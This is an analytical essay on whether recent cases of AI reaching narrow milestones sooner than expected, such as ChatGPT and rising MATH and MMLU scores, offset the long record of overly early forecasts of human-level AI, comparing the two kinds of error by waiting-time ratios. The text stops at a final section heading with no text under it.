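# Can Early AI Milestones Offset the Failed Forecasts of Human-Level AI?

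## Two kinds of forecast and how their errors are compared

Since the 1950s, researchers have published forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people, and every forecast whose date has passed was too early. The mathematician I. J. Good, for instance, guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would reach the level of a baby Newton "and better" and be designing their own successors. Luke Muehlhauser traced that guess and many others in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

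Recent forecasts about single tasks have missed in the other direction, with AI doing some tasks sooner than expected. In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked about 740 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. For five of these, including giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, the median estimate was between four and ten years. About three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a panel of judges ruled that it could do all five, as the essayist Scott Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

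In debates about when human-level AI will arrive, some people take the old misses as a reason to move today's forecasts later, while others reply that the recent misses cancel out the old ones. Judging between these views requires comparing rather different kinds of error, and we need some terms to do that.

### Terms

A general-date forecast gives the year in which AI will match or exceed humans across all or nearly all tasks. A narrow milestone forecast gives the year in which AI will do one specified task, or the score it will reach on one specified test. A forecast of either kind is an optimistic miss if the date was too early or the predicted progress too fast, and a pessimistic miss if the date was too late or the predicted progress too slow. "Optimistic" here means only too early or too fast, not hopeful, so someone who dreaded thinking machines and expected them by 1978 still made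 an optimistic miss.

Many of the forecasts in this debate come from the AI Impacts surveys, which have put both kinds of question to machine-learning researchers since 2016. The general question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round and defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also instructed respondents to ignore roles where being human is an advantage, such as jury member, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption. This is a high bar, because HLMI would not have arrived if software did all the world's office work but no machine could fold laundry as cheaply as a person.

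A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, half of all events will arrive before the median and half after it, so only a run of misses on one side suggests a bias. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent either for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or for the chances that it would arrive within 10, 25 and 50 years. They fitted a curve of cumulative probability to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50% as the group's median. The median was 2061, 45 years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within nine years. Respondents disagreed a good deal. The median was 30 years away for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The Hungarian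 news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the overall median has since moved to 2042, based on answers that AI Impacts gathered in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

In forecasting, a confidence interval is a range of dates that should contain the true date with a stated probability. A respondent who names a 10% year and a 90% year has given an 80% interval (Alexander mistakenly calls it a 90% interval). Intervals help to separate large errors from small ones. If an event arrives before the 10% year, the forecaster gave it less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. By Alexander's count, eight of the nine milestones that AI had reached when he graded the 2022 survey arrived that early. The bands that Grace and colleagues drew around their milestone dates are narrower, running from the 25% year to the 75% year. They show the respondents' uncertainty,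 so polling more people would not necessarily shrink them.

### The discount argument and the offset reply

The discount argument has three steps.

1. Past general-date forecasts came due too soon.
2. Today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones, both in how they reach their dates and in the dates they give.
3. Today's forecasts therefore probably err in the same direction, and a reader should move their dates later.

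By 2016, Muehlhauser had encountered roughly this argument, that the field had a history of hype and that current projections were likely to be too optimistic as well. The argument starts from the failed forecasts of Good and some of his contemporaries.

The best-known support for the resemblance is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took 95 published predictions of human-level AI, reduced each to a single date and measured how far ahead that date was. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 33 predictions by non-experts showed almost the same pattern, as did the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions may well suffer from "the same biases and errors" as their predecessors.

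AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in that inference. If one person in 1970 predicted human-level AI in 20 years and another predicted it in 60, by 2012 the first prediction would have failed and the second would still be open. Failed predictions are therefore mostly old and mostly have short time horizons. If they nevertheless resemble the whole collection, the newer predictions must have shorter horizons than the older ones did. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found would then point to a difference between past and present forecasters.

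AI Impacts then compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly and found them much alike, which partly restores the discount argument. The evidence from before 1980 is mixed. The collection's six public predictions from that period were all shorter than its overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest. But the median answer in a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. The people who made the early public predictions seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues, so a correction based on those predictions may not suit a survey median.

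The last step also goes beyond what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. They called for much wider uncertainty around any date, not a later date. Alexander objects to any one-way correction. He argues that forecasters already try to allow for known biases, and that readers who treat unreliable forecasts as a reason to shift the date always seem to shift it towards the view they already held.

The offset reply is that some recent forecasts of narrow milestones were too pessimistic, and that these errors should reduce or cancel the correction made for past forecasts of human-level AI that were too optimistic. If they cancel it fully, today's forecast dates for human-level AI stay where the forecasters put them. Moving those dates earlier would require separate evidence.

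### The waiting-time ratio

Comparing a guess from 1962 with one from 2022 calls for a common scale. A simple one divides the time the event took by the time the forecaster expected:

ratio = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

A ratio of 1 is an exact hit. Values below 1 are pessimistic misses and values above 1 are optimistic ones.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
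| Invented example, early arrival | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Invented example, late arrival | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| 2022 survey: good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 years | about 3 months | about 0.025 |
| Good's 1962 guess of 1978 | 16 years | at least 64 years by 2026 | at least 4 |

In 1959 Good also treated errors as ratios when he put the wait for a useful artificial brain at "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range of about 13 to 30 years. Grace and colleagues likewise used the logarithm of the years until HLMI when they tested which respondents gave longer forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, taking twice as long as forecast and taking half as long are equal and opposite errors. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts were too optimistic overall. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms,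 is 1, which correctly indicates no overall bias.

The ratio gives only a lower bound when the event has not yet happened, as in Good's case, and it cannot be used when the event came before the forecast. For example, the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would play poker at the level of the World Series of Poker champion in 2027, but the judges held that a program called Pluribus had already done so in 2019.

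Applying the ratio to a current forecast shows how much an offset would matter. The latest AI Impacts median for HLMI was 18 years after the survey. A ratio of 4, from the old general forecasts, would stretch that wait to 72 years and move the date to 2096. Averaging that 4 with a ratio of 0.5 from narrow forecasts, with equal weight on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1.4 and a date near 2050. Replacing 0.5 with 0.025 gives about 0.3 and a date around 2030. These dates are not estimates, and the 66-year spread between them comes from the choice of which errors to pool.

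Averaging the two records makes sense only if both measure the same tendency. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio is the sum of a constant bias and random error. If forecasters have the same bias on every question about AI, the random error averages out as more questions come in, and narrow milestones provide extra data on a bias that also affects general dates. If they have one bias about tasks and another about general AI, the average estimates neither. For example, a builder may finish small repairs in half the time she quotes but take four times as long as quoted to build a house. A client who wants a house should multiply her quote by 4, not by her average of 1.4 across all jobs. That average would also depend on how many repairs she did that year, much as a pooled AI record would depend on which questions people chose to ask. The 2016 survey had 32 narrow milestones and only a couple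 of ways of asking about general AI. The milestones also aren't independent, since a single product release accounted for five of them.

These errors could arise without a consistent bias. Alexander noticed that respondents in 2016 and in 2022 gave much the same estimates, counted from the survey date, of about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for middling ones and about 50 for hard ones. Someone who answers "ten years" for every middling task is too pessimistic when the task takes one year and too optimistic when it takes forty. The average ratio then depends more on the mix of tasks on the list than on any bias in the forecaster.

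### Four points in dispute

Whether early milestones can offset the failed forecasts of human-level AI depends on which forecasts can be graded yet, whether recent forecasts of narrow milestones have missed mostly in one direction, whether errors in narrow forecasts are linked to errors in forecasts of human-level AI, and whether the targets stayed the same.

Grading forecasts before every event has happened leads to censoring, a loss of information because some errors cannot yet appear. Until general AI exists, a forecast of its arrival date can prove too optimistic but not too pessimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was drafted mainly by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Fixed-date questions avoid this problem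 because they ask about the state of things on a set day, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year. On that day, graders can tell whether a forecast was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Whether the errors on narrow milestones lean towards pessimism depends partly on which forecasts one counts. Alexander graded the 2016 respondents as too early on six milestones and too late on six, and the 2022 respondents as too late on nine and too early on none. But his grading of the 2022 survey could not have found any forecasts that were too early, because he did it in 2023 and none of the survey's medians fell before 2024.

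Errors in narrow and general forecasts could be linked in two ways. The same people might bring the same bias to both kinds of question, which one can test where they answered both. Or the narrow tasks might be steps towards general AI, so that an early success brings general AI closer whatever the forecasters' biases. Several founders of the field treated chess as a proxy task in this sense, one whose solution they took as a sign of general ability.

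A forecaster can look wrong because the target changed. An earlier survey defined HLMI as machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and Grace and colleagues raised that to every task, done better and more cheaply than people do it. Wording matters even within one survey. In 2016, AI Impacts also asked about the automation of all occupations, which Grace and colleagues considered logically similar to HLMI. The median forecast was 2138, compared with 2061 for HLMI, and the gap was still 56 years in the latest round. Informal standards also change because of what writers on the subject call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If the standard rises after a forecast, the measured wait and the ratio both increase, even if the forecaster was right about what machines would be able to do.

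## The case that early milestones offset the old misses

*Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) reviews two years of predictions by Eli Lifland, who then topped the leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER. It found that he and his competitors had badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on two tests. A reader made the offset argument in a comment. The reader thought the forecasts had all erred on the slow side, and inferred that "we should probably expect HLAI to happen faster than expected as well" (HLAI is human-level AI).

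The commenter also suggested that forecasters rely less on inside views, their own detailed pictures of how AI will develop, because these had mostly been wrong. Forecasters taking an outside view would instead start from the general rate at which technology advances. Using a "very sketchy" collection of dates when people had solved hard technical challenges, the commenter guessed that human-level AI was about 35 years away on a pure outside view. Fast progress in machine learning would then be a reason to shorten that estimate.

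These two suggestions can move a forecast in opposite directions. The misses suggest that AI will come sooner only because progress was faster than forecast, but they would support outside views equally well if it had been slower. Lifland's median for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) was around 2050, 28 years away, so switching to the 35-year outside view without the adjustment for machine learning would have moved his date later.

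Lifland replied that a few data points should not change anyone's view much. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had found weak evidence that its users overestimated progress. He considered the two language-model tests more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not relevant enough to strongly outweigh that finding.

### Four premises

The commenter leaves out most of the steps between a surprising test score and a date for human-level AI. The strongest version of the argument has four premises.

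1. Relevance: recent errors concern the present method of building AI, so they are a better guide to its future than errors about the programs of the 1960s.
2. Shared forecasters: the people who made the recent errors, or people much like them, also produce today's general-date forecasts.
3. Scoring: graders can check the recent forecasts now, whereas a general date stays open until it passes or the event happens.
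4. Parts and whole: people who misjudge how fast AI gains particular abilities probably misjudge, in the same direction, how soon it will have all of them.

Much of the evidence that early milestones are relevant comes from Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's 2023 article for the blog Planned Obsolescence. They describe a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021 on the platform Hypermind. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best score any model would reach by June 2022 on each of two tests, the same two for which Lifland's forecasts were wrong. One test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from professional and academic subjects, and the other, MATH, has problems from high-school mathematics contests.

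| Test | Best score when the test appeared | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's forecast was lower still, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Even the people who built MATH had observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress.

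These errors were about language models, the systems behind most current hopes of general AI. I. J. Good's 1962 guess was about a kind of machine nobody had yet built, so his error is weak evidence of how quickly large neural networks improve. Lifland's explanation of his own miss also concerns current methods. He thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements remained once the language model GPT-3 had drawn people into the field.

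Cotra and Piper support the premise about shared forecasters mainly with testimony. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He then watched machines learn to translate, answer difficult questions intelligibly and write poetry, and said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Hofstadter's case fits the argument well, since surprises about particular tasks upset his expectation about human-like minds, but it is one man's recollection of what he used to think. Better evidence would come from people who wrote down both kinds of forecast in advance, as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did.

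Scored forecasts from 2025 and 2026 show that AI progress kept surprising forecasters after ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports on LEAP, a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. After seeing newer results, the institute wrote that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, on what appears to be the same measure. On those figures, AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early.

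Todd makes the broadest recent case for the premises. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months later, he concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress. As a member of the LEAP panel, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account, AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts, and both groups underestimated progress.

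He also reports forecasting errors outside of tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. This supports the premise about parts and whole, because revenue depends on whether customers find AI useful for a wide range of work, and a company cannot raise it just by tuning a model to one test. But Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right.

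Todd's diagnosis of his own mistakes shows why the last premise is difficult. He assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 might slow down again, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who makes that mistake will probably also predict that general AI will arrive later than it does. He also misread how test scores rise. He had been thinking in percentage points, but he now treats a move from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a move from 10% to 20%. Thinking in percentage points produces bad forecasts of test scores but need not affect other forecasts.

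### Three versions of the claim

People who cite early milestones may be making a modest claim or a very strong one.

| Version | Advice about today's dates for human-level AI | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Do not assume that hype has made them too early | The premises about scoring and shared forecasters |
| Cancelling | Leave them where the forecasters put them | All four premises, and errors of matching size |
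| Reversing | Move them earlier | All four premises, and a bias that forecasters have not yet corrected |

The modest version of the case is the easiest to defend, because a handful of graded forecasts that were too slow is enough to show that AI forecasters do not always predict progress too early. Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) describes how one sceptic came to accept at least this much. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, a movement he knew mainly for its work on global health and animal welfare. Most of the people he met wanted to talk about the risks of AI, and he wrote an article warning that a technology that did not exist was distracting them. He now says he "was wrong to dismiss" the possibility that AI would prove hugely important.

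Matthews traces the error to two habits. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted any argument that required many leaps of imagination. Neither habit depends on the record of missed dates, so his experience is relevant to a more general reluctance to believe AI forecasts. The discount argument is one form of that reluctance.

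Matthews then makes a stronger claim, that he now trusts the people who took AI seriously in 2015 much more than he used to. He cites the forecasts for 2025 that Cotra and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, whose main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews thinks the total is likely to be $650–700 billion.

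This is good evidence about those individuals. It is weaker evidence about dates, because the 2015 view that Matthews credits was that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously. That view gave no year, so its timing could not be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Choosing whom to trust after seeing who was right also carries some risk. Matthews cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case in which the same style of speculation went badly wrong. He still doubts some of the predictions he now takes seriously, such as 30% annual economic growth.

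The cancelling version is harder to defend than it looks. Let G be the waiting-time ratio from the old general-date forecasts, N the ratio from recent narrow ones, and w the share of the weight that a reader gives to the narrow record. The two records cancel exactly when

w = log G ÷ (log G − log N)

For the two records to offset exactly when G is 4 and N is 0.5, w has to be two thirds. If N is 0.025, as for the survey question that ChatGPT settled within months, w has to be about 27%. Putting more weight than that on the narrow record moves the date earlier, and putting less leaves some of the old discount. The relevance premise supports giving the recent record more weight, but it doesn't specify how much. The first part of this version to fail is therefore the claim that the sizes match.

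A defender could reach the same advice more safely by arguing that forecasts from the 1960s carry no information about today's. That would remove the discount without relying on early milestones. But the argument would no longer be that early milestones offset the old misses, and it would leave open whether the recent errors should move forecast dates earlier.

Lifland's revisions are an example of a partial move. After the MATH result, he brought forward his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, cutting the wait from 25 years to 11. His median for transformative AI moved from about 2060 to about 2050, cutting that wait from 38 years to 28. On a logarithmic scale, the wait for transformative AI shrank a little over a third as much as the wait for the gold medal. Even that overstates the effect of the MATH result, because he said that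 other people's arguments had also influenced him, as had second thoughts about his own scepticism.

### Where the reversing version gives way

Cotra and Piper expected experts to be surprised again, mainly because the experts were underestimating how much companies would spend on training. Participants in one large tournament had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million, while Cotra thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Her warning was about language models over the next few years. It extends to the date of human-level AI only if forecasters keep making the same error after they have noticed it.

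Some forecasters have already corrected this error. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) grades the predictions he made in July 2022 for June 2023. The true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Todd says his forecasts also improved once he understood his mistakes. Moving such forecasters' dates earlier would correct them twice. The LEAP results show that not everyone has made this correction, so the case for an earlier date is stronger for a survey median than for an individual who has already adjusted.

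For some forecasters the right correction may even be a later date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own widely read scenario of very rapid progress and found that the quantities it forecast had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the figure at about 75%. These figures correspond to waiting-time ratios of roughly 1.5 and 1.3, which are optimistic misses. Lifland has thus missed in both directions within a few years. (Todd points out that the scenario showed what its authors thought the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median.)

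AI company leaders also expected events too early, according to Todd. Events they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, which is fair if the error is measured in months. But some events took up to three times as long as predicted, which is not far below the minimum of four times for Good's guess.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot yet be counted as too pessimistic, because it has not arrived. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation human-level AI would require and when developers could afford it, and its central date fell in the 2050s. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that most of the report's premises were right but its conclusion was twenty years too late. He bases this verdict on current opinion, which he says places human-level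 AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Counting the report as a pessimistic miss and then moving current dates earlier would be circular, because the report looks late only by comparison with those dates.

The premise about parts and whole weakens both the cancelling and the reversing versions. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This is consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag. The analyst doubted that some of the other measures were informative about AI, and one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly do other work. Revenue figures from 2026 are also evidence against such a lag. Still, the tournament shows that forecasters can be too pessimistic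 about test scores while being too optimistic about other signs of progress.

Lifland acknowledged this difficulty when he changed his own forecast dates. He called his method "very brittle" because he was adjusting based on how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

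## The case that the two records cannot offset each other

Some critics of the offset think Lifland's difficulty has no solution, because doing well on particular tasks is different from having general intelligence. They conclude that early milestones are little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Other critics think people judge the arrival of AI so badly that neither record shows whether today's predicted dates are too early or too late.

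### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave an early version of the different-targets view in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. The paper surveyed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In translation, researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that converted a text piece by piece, and many of them thought a working system was close. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting one. In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that machines could play on a full-sized board, though poorly.

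The underlying mistake, which the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, is to treat success on a simple system as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus adopted the term and mocked the idea that researchers had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", in a passage that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this idea to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

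The comparison applies directly to whether early milestones can offset failed forecasts. Suppose observers had forecast how fast the monkey would climb, and it reached each branch in half the expected time. Their forecasts would have been too pessimistic, with a waiting-time ratio of 0.5. But that would be no reason to expect an earlier moon landing, because reaching the moon takes a rocket and climbing doesn't produce one.

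Pointing out the fallacy does not show that AI research is like climbing a tree, and Dreyfus argued for that separately. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as noughts and crosses, could make limited progress on games too large to calculate fully, such as chess and Go, and could not handle everyday activities that depend on context, including translation between natural languages. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work "very prescient", and he was right that the optimists of his day would be disappointed. But he put the boundary in the wrong place. In 2021, Mitchell listed chess, Go and translation among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus was writing mainly about programs that follow explicit rules, and he allowed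 that a quite different kind of computer might do better. The neural networks that now translate text are arguably different in the way he had in mind, but they run on digital computers, which he thought could not translate.

Mitchell also explains why forecasts of when general AI will arrive go wrong. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in one area, they often assume that the field is much further along towards general AI. People have described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards it. If she is right, early milestones help to cause the overoptimistic forecasts that they are supposed to offset, because forecasters who see a machine master a task earlier than expected bring their dates for general AI too far forward.

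Something like this may have happened on Metaculus. Alexander describes a question about an AI that could, among other things, pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. After GPT-3 came out, the forecast date fell from 2055 to 2033, then users added back about 15 years "for approximately no reason". But the date dropped again in spring 2022 and was still low when Alexander wrote in 2023, so users may have been closer to right when they first lowered the date than when they raised it.

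### What the tests measure

Mitchell doubts that tests measure the abilities they are named after. By 2021, machines had outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She argues that each test covers only a very limited version of the skill. A model can also get many answers right by using statistical patterns, without learning the skill.

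The choice of tasks may add to the problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to an adult level on intelligence tests but hard to get them to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Mitchell cites a similar point by the psychologist Gary Marcus, that charades is easy for people but much harder for AI than Go, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Researchers can also write and mark a mathematics test far more easily than a test of charades. Lists of narrow milestones therefore probably contain too many tasks that machines are good at, and the milestones on them that arrived earlier than forecast are a skewed sample of what general AI requires.

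But judgements about which tasks are hard for machines can quickly become outdated. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many people expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and question whether general AI is a target at all. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, with which both are affiliated, they think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not a clear or actionable threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody on the Manhattan Project could have doubted whether a bomb had gone off, but they expect people to disagree about whether a given system is AGI and to settle the matter only in retrospect.

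Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how people define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They reply that this describes the state of the world, which nobody can test for in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike inner understanding, which researchers have no good way to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

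This makes forecasts of HLMI hard to grade. They are about feasibility, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will know what AI could do in real jobs until people have tried it throughout the economy, which they expect to take decades, as it did with electricity and computing. A forecast of 2042 could then be correct, but nobody might be able to confirm it for years. The old forecasts are less vulnerable. No sensible definition would count the machines of 1978 as the successor-designing machines that Good expected, so he was wrong.

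### Fast tests and late dates

Ege Erdil, a forecaster and co-founder of the company Mechanize, defends the different-targets view and has argued publicly that transformative AI is decades away. According to a survey analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, a forecaster can expect test scores to rise quickly and still give a late date for HLMI if he thinks the tests are a poor guide to how close it is. The analysis describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 when he described the disagreement.

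Splitting the wait for general AI into two parts shows what follows for the offset. Let M be the forecast number of years until AI passes some set of tests, and R the number of years from then until general AI. If the tests fall early, so that their waiting-time ratio is r, the ratio for the whole wait is

(r × M + R) ÷ (M + R)

| Invented forecaster | M | R | Forecast wait | Wait if the tests take half as long | Ratio |
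|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the tests | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years | 0.67 |
| Doubts the tests | 4 years | 26 years | 30 years | 28 years | 0.93 |

Both forecasters made the same error about the tests. The one who doubts the tests can admit the error and move her date for general AI by only two years out of 30. She has to move it further only if the early success also changes her estimate of R.

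Test scores alone therefore cannot refute Erdil, however early they arrive. This protects his position from the offset, but he still needs other evidence that R is long. Some relevant evidence comes from a survey analysed by Epoch AI, in which 421 people forecast at the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of the year. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. Evidently, people can expect HLMI late and still make decent short-term forecasts. But the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and they reached $30.4 billion. Customers would presumably not have paid so much for AI if it were passing tests without becoming more useful.

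### The reply that today's systems are general

The monkey comparison works best for systems that do one thing. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was weak evidence about anything else. In May 2022, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT met five survey milestones with one release. When one system does well at many tasks that its makers did not program separately, the tasks probably draw on some shared ability, and improvements in that ability are better evidence about general AI than a chess victory.

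Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They call OpenAI's 2025 model o3 a generalist agent because it can search the web and use other software while it works through a problem. They think a more reliable version would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. It would be superhuman at chess, for example, because it could download a chess engine. But they point out that a system built this way cannot learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrain it, and they expect that companies will have to make AI useful one field at a time.

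This weakens the different-targets view but does not refute it. A reader can no longer dismiss every early milestone as progress that brings human-level AI no closer, but the generality of current systems does not show how large R is.

### Poor judgement without a direction

People who take the no-correction view can accept that the targets are related, because their complaint is about the forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into expertise to list the conditions under which experts tend to judge well, and found that forecasting a date for human-level AI meets almost none of them. The only one it clearly meets is that people expect and tolerate errors. Forecasting next year's best test score meets many more of them.

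| Experts tend to judge well when | Date of human-level AI | Next year's test score |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback, preferably soon | Most never get any | They get it within a year |
| The task repeats | The event happens once | New scores appear regularly |
| They can break the problem into parts | No agreed way to do so | They can extend past scores model by model |
| They can analyse it objectively | Many rely on untested impressions | They have numerical data |

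Armstrong and Sotala also separate progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate how long work will take reasonably well, at least on projects they aren't part of. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because they know they cannot predict an insight. Anyone who forecasts AI from the growth of computing power has to show that no such insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters skip this step.

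A forecaster who faces these difficulties, such as a lack of feedback, can predict dates that are too early or too late. Armstrong and Sotala's conditions are therefore reasons to expect large random errors, which a reader cannot remove by shifting every date in the same direction.

It is also hard to tell in advance which forecasters to trust. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field of AI, with Dreyfus's criticism. They write that the Dartmouth predictions should, by all reasonable measures, have been much more reliable than those of Dreyfus, an outsider, yet Dreyfus did better. They also asked volunteers to check old predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The volunteers found the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasters who grade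 themselves, as Todd and Lifland did.

### Counting the same mistakes twice

A discount can also correct an error that the forecaster has already corrected. Suppose a researcher first thinks that human-level AI is nine years away. She remembers how often people have announced it too soon, so she doubles the figure and publishes 18. A reader who also believes that first guesses are too short by a factor of two might double the published figure and get 36 years, correcting for the same bias a second time.

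To avoid double-counting, the reader has to know how much correction a published date already contains. Alexander knows some of the survey respondents and describes them as people who think hard about their own biases. He adds that Cotra wrote at length about her possible biases and how she had adjusted for them. But he also observes that many respondents had worked on things like computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms. That would help explain why two ways of asking about it in 2016 gave medians 77 years apart, and it is a reason to doubt that the typical respondent corrected for bias. The double-counting objection is therefore strong against discounting Cotra's date but much weaker against discounting a survey median.

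Alexander mainly warns against assuming that unreliable forecasts err in one particular direction, when they could err in either. The forecasts he reviewed put human-level AI roughly 10 to 40 years away. One reader may reason that bad forecasters fall for hype, so the wait must be longer. Another may reason that they cling to the status quo, so it must be shorter. Alexander objects that such readers replace hundreds of people's considered guesses about their possible errors with a spur-of-the-moment guess.

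Greater uncertainty should widen the range on both sides. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of a range of 10 to 40 years is 20, with a factor of two on either side. Doubling the width on that scale gives 5 to 80 years, and the middle is still 20. Arrival within ten years and a wait of more than 40 both become more likely.

### What a weak record is still worth

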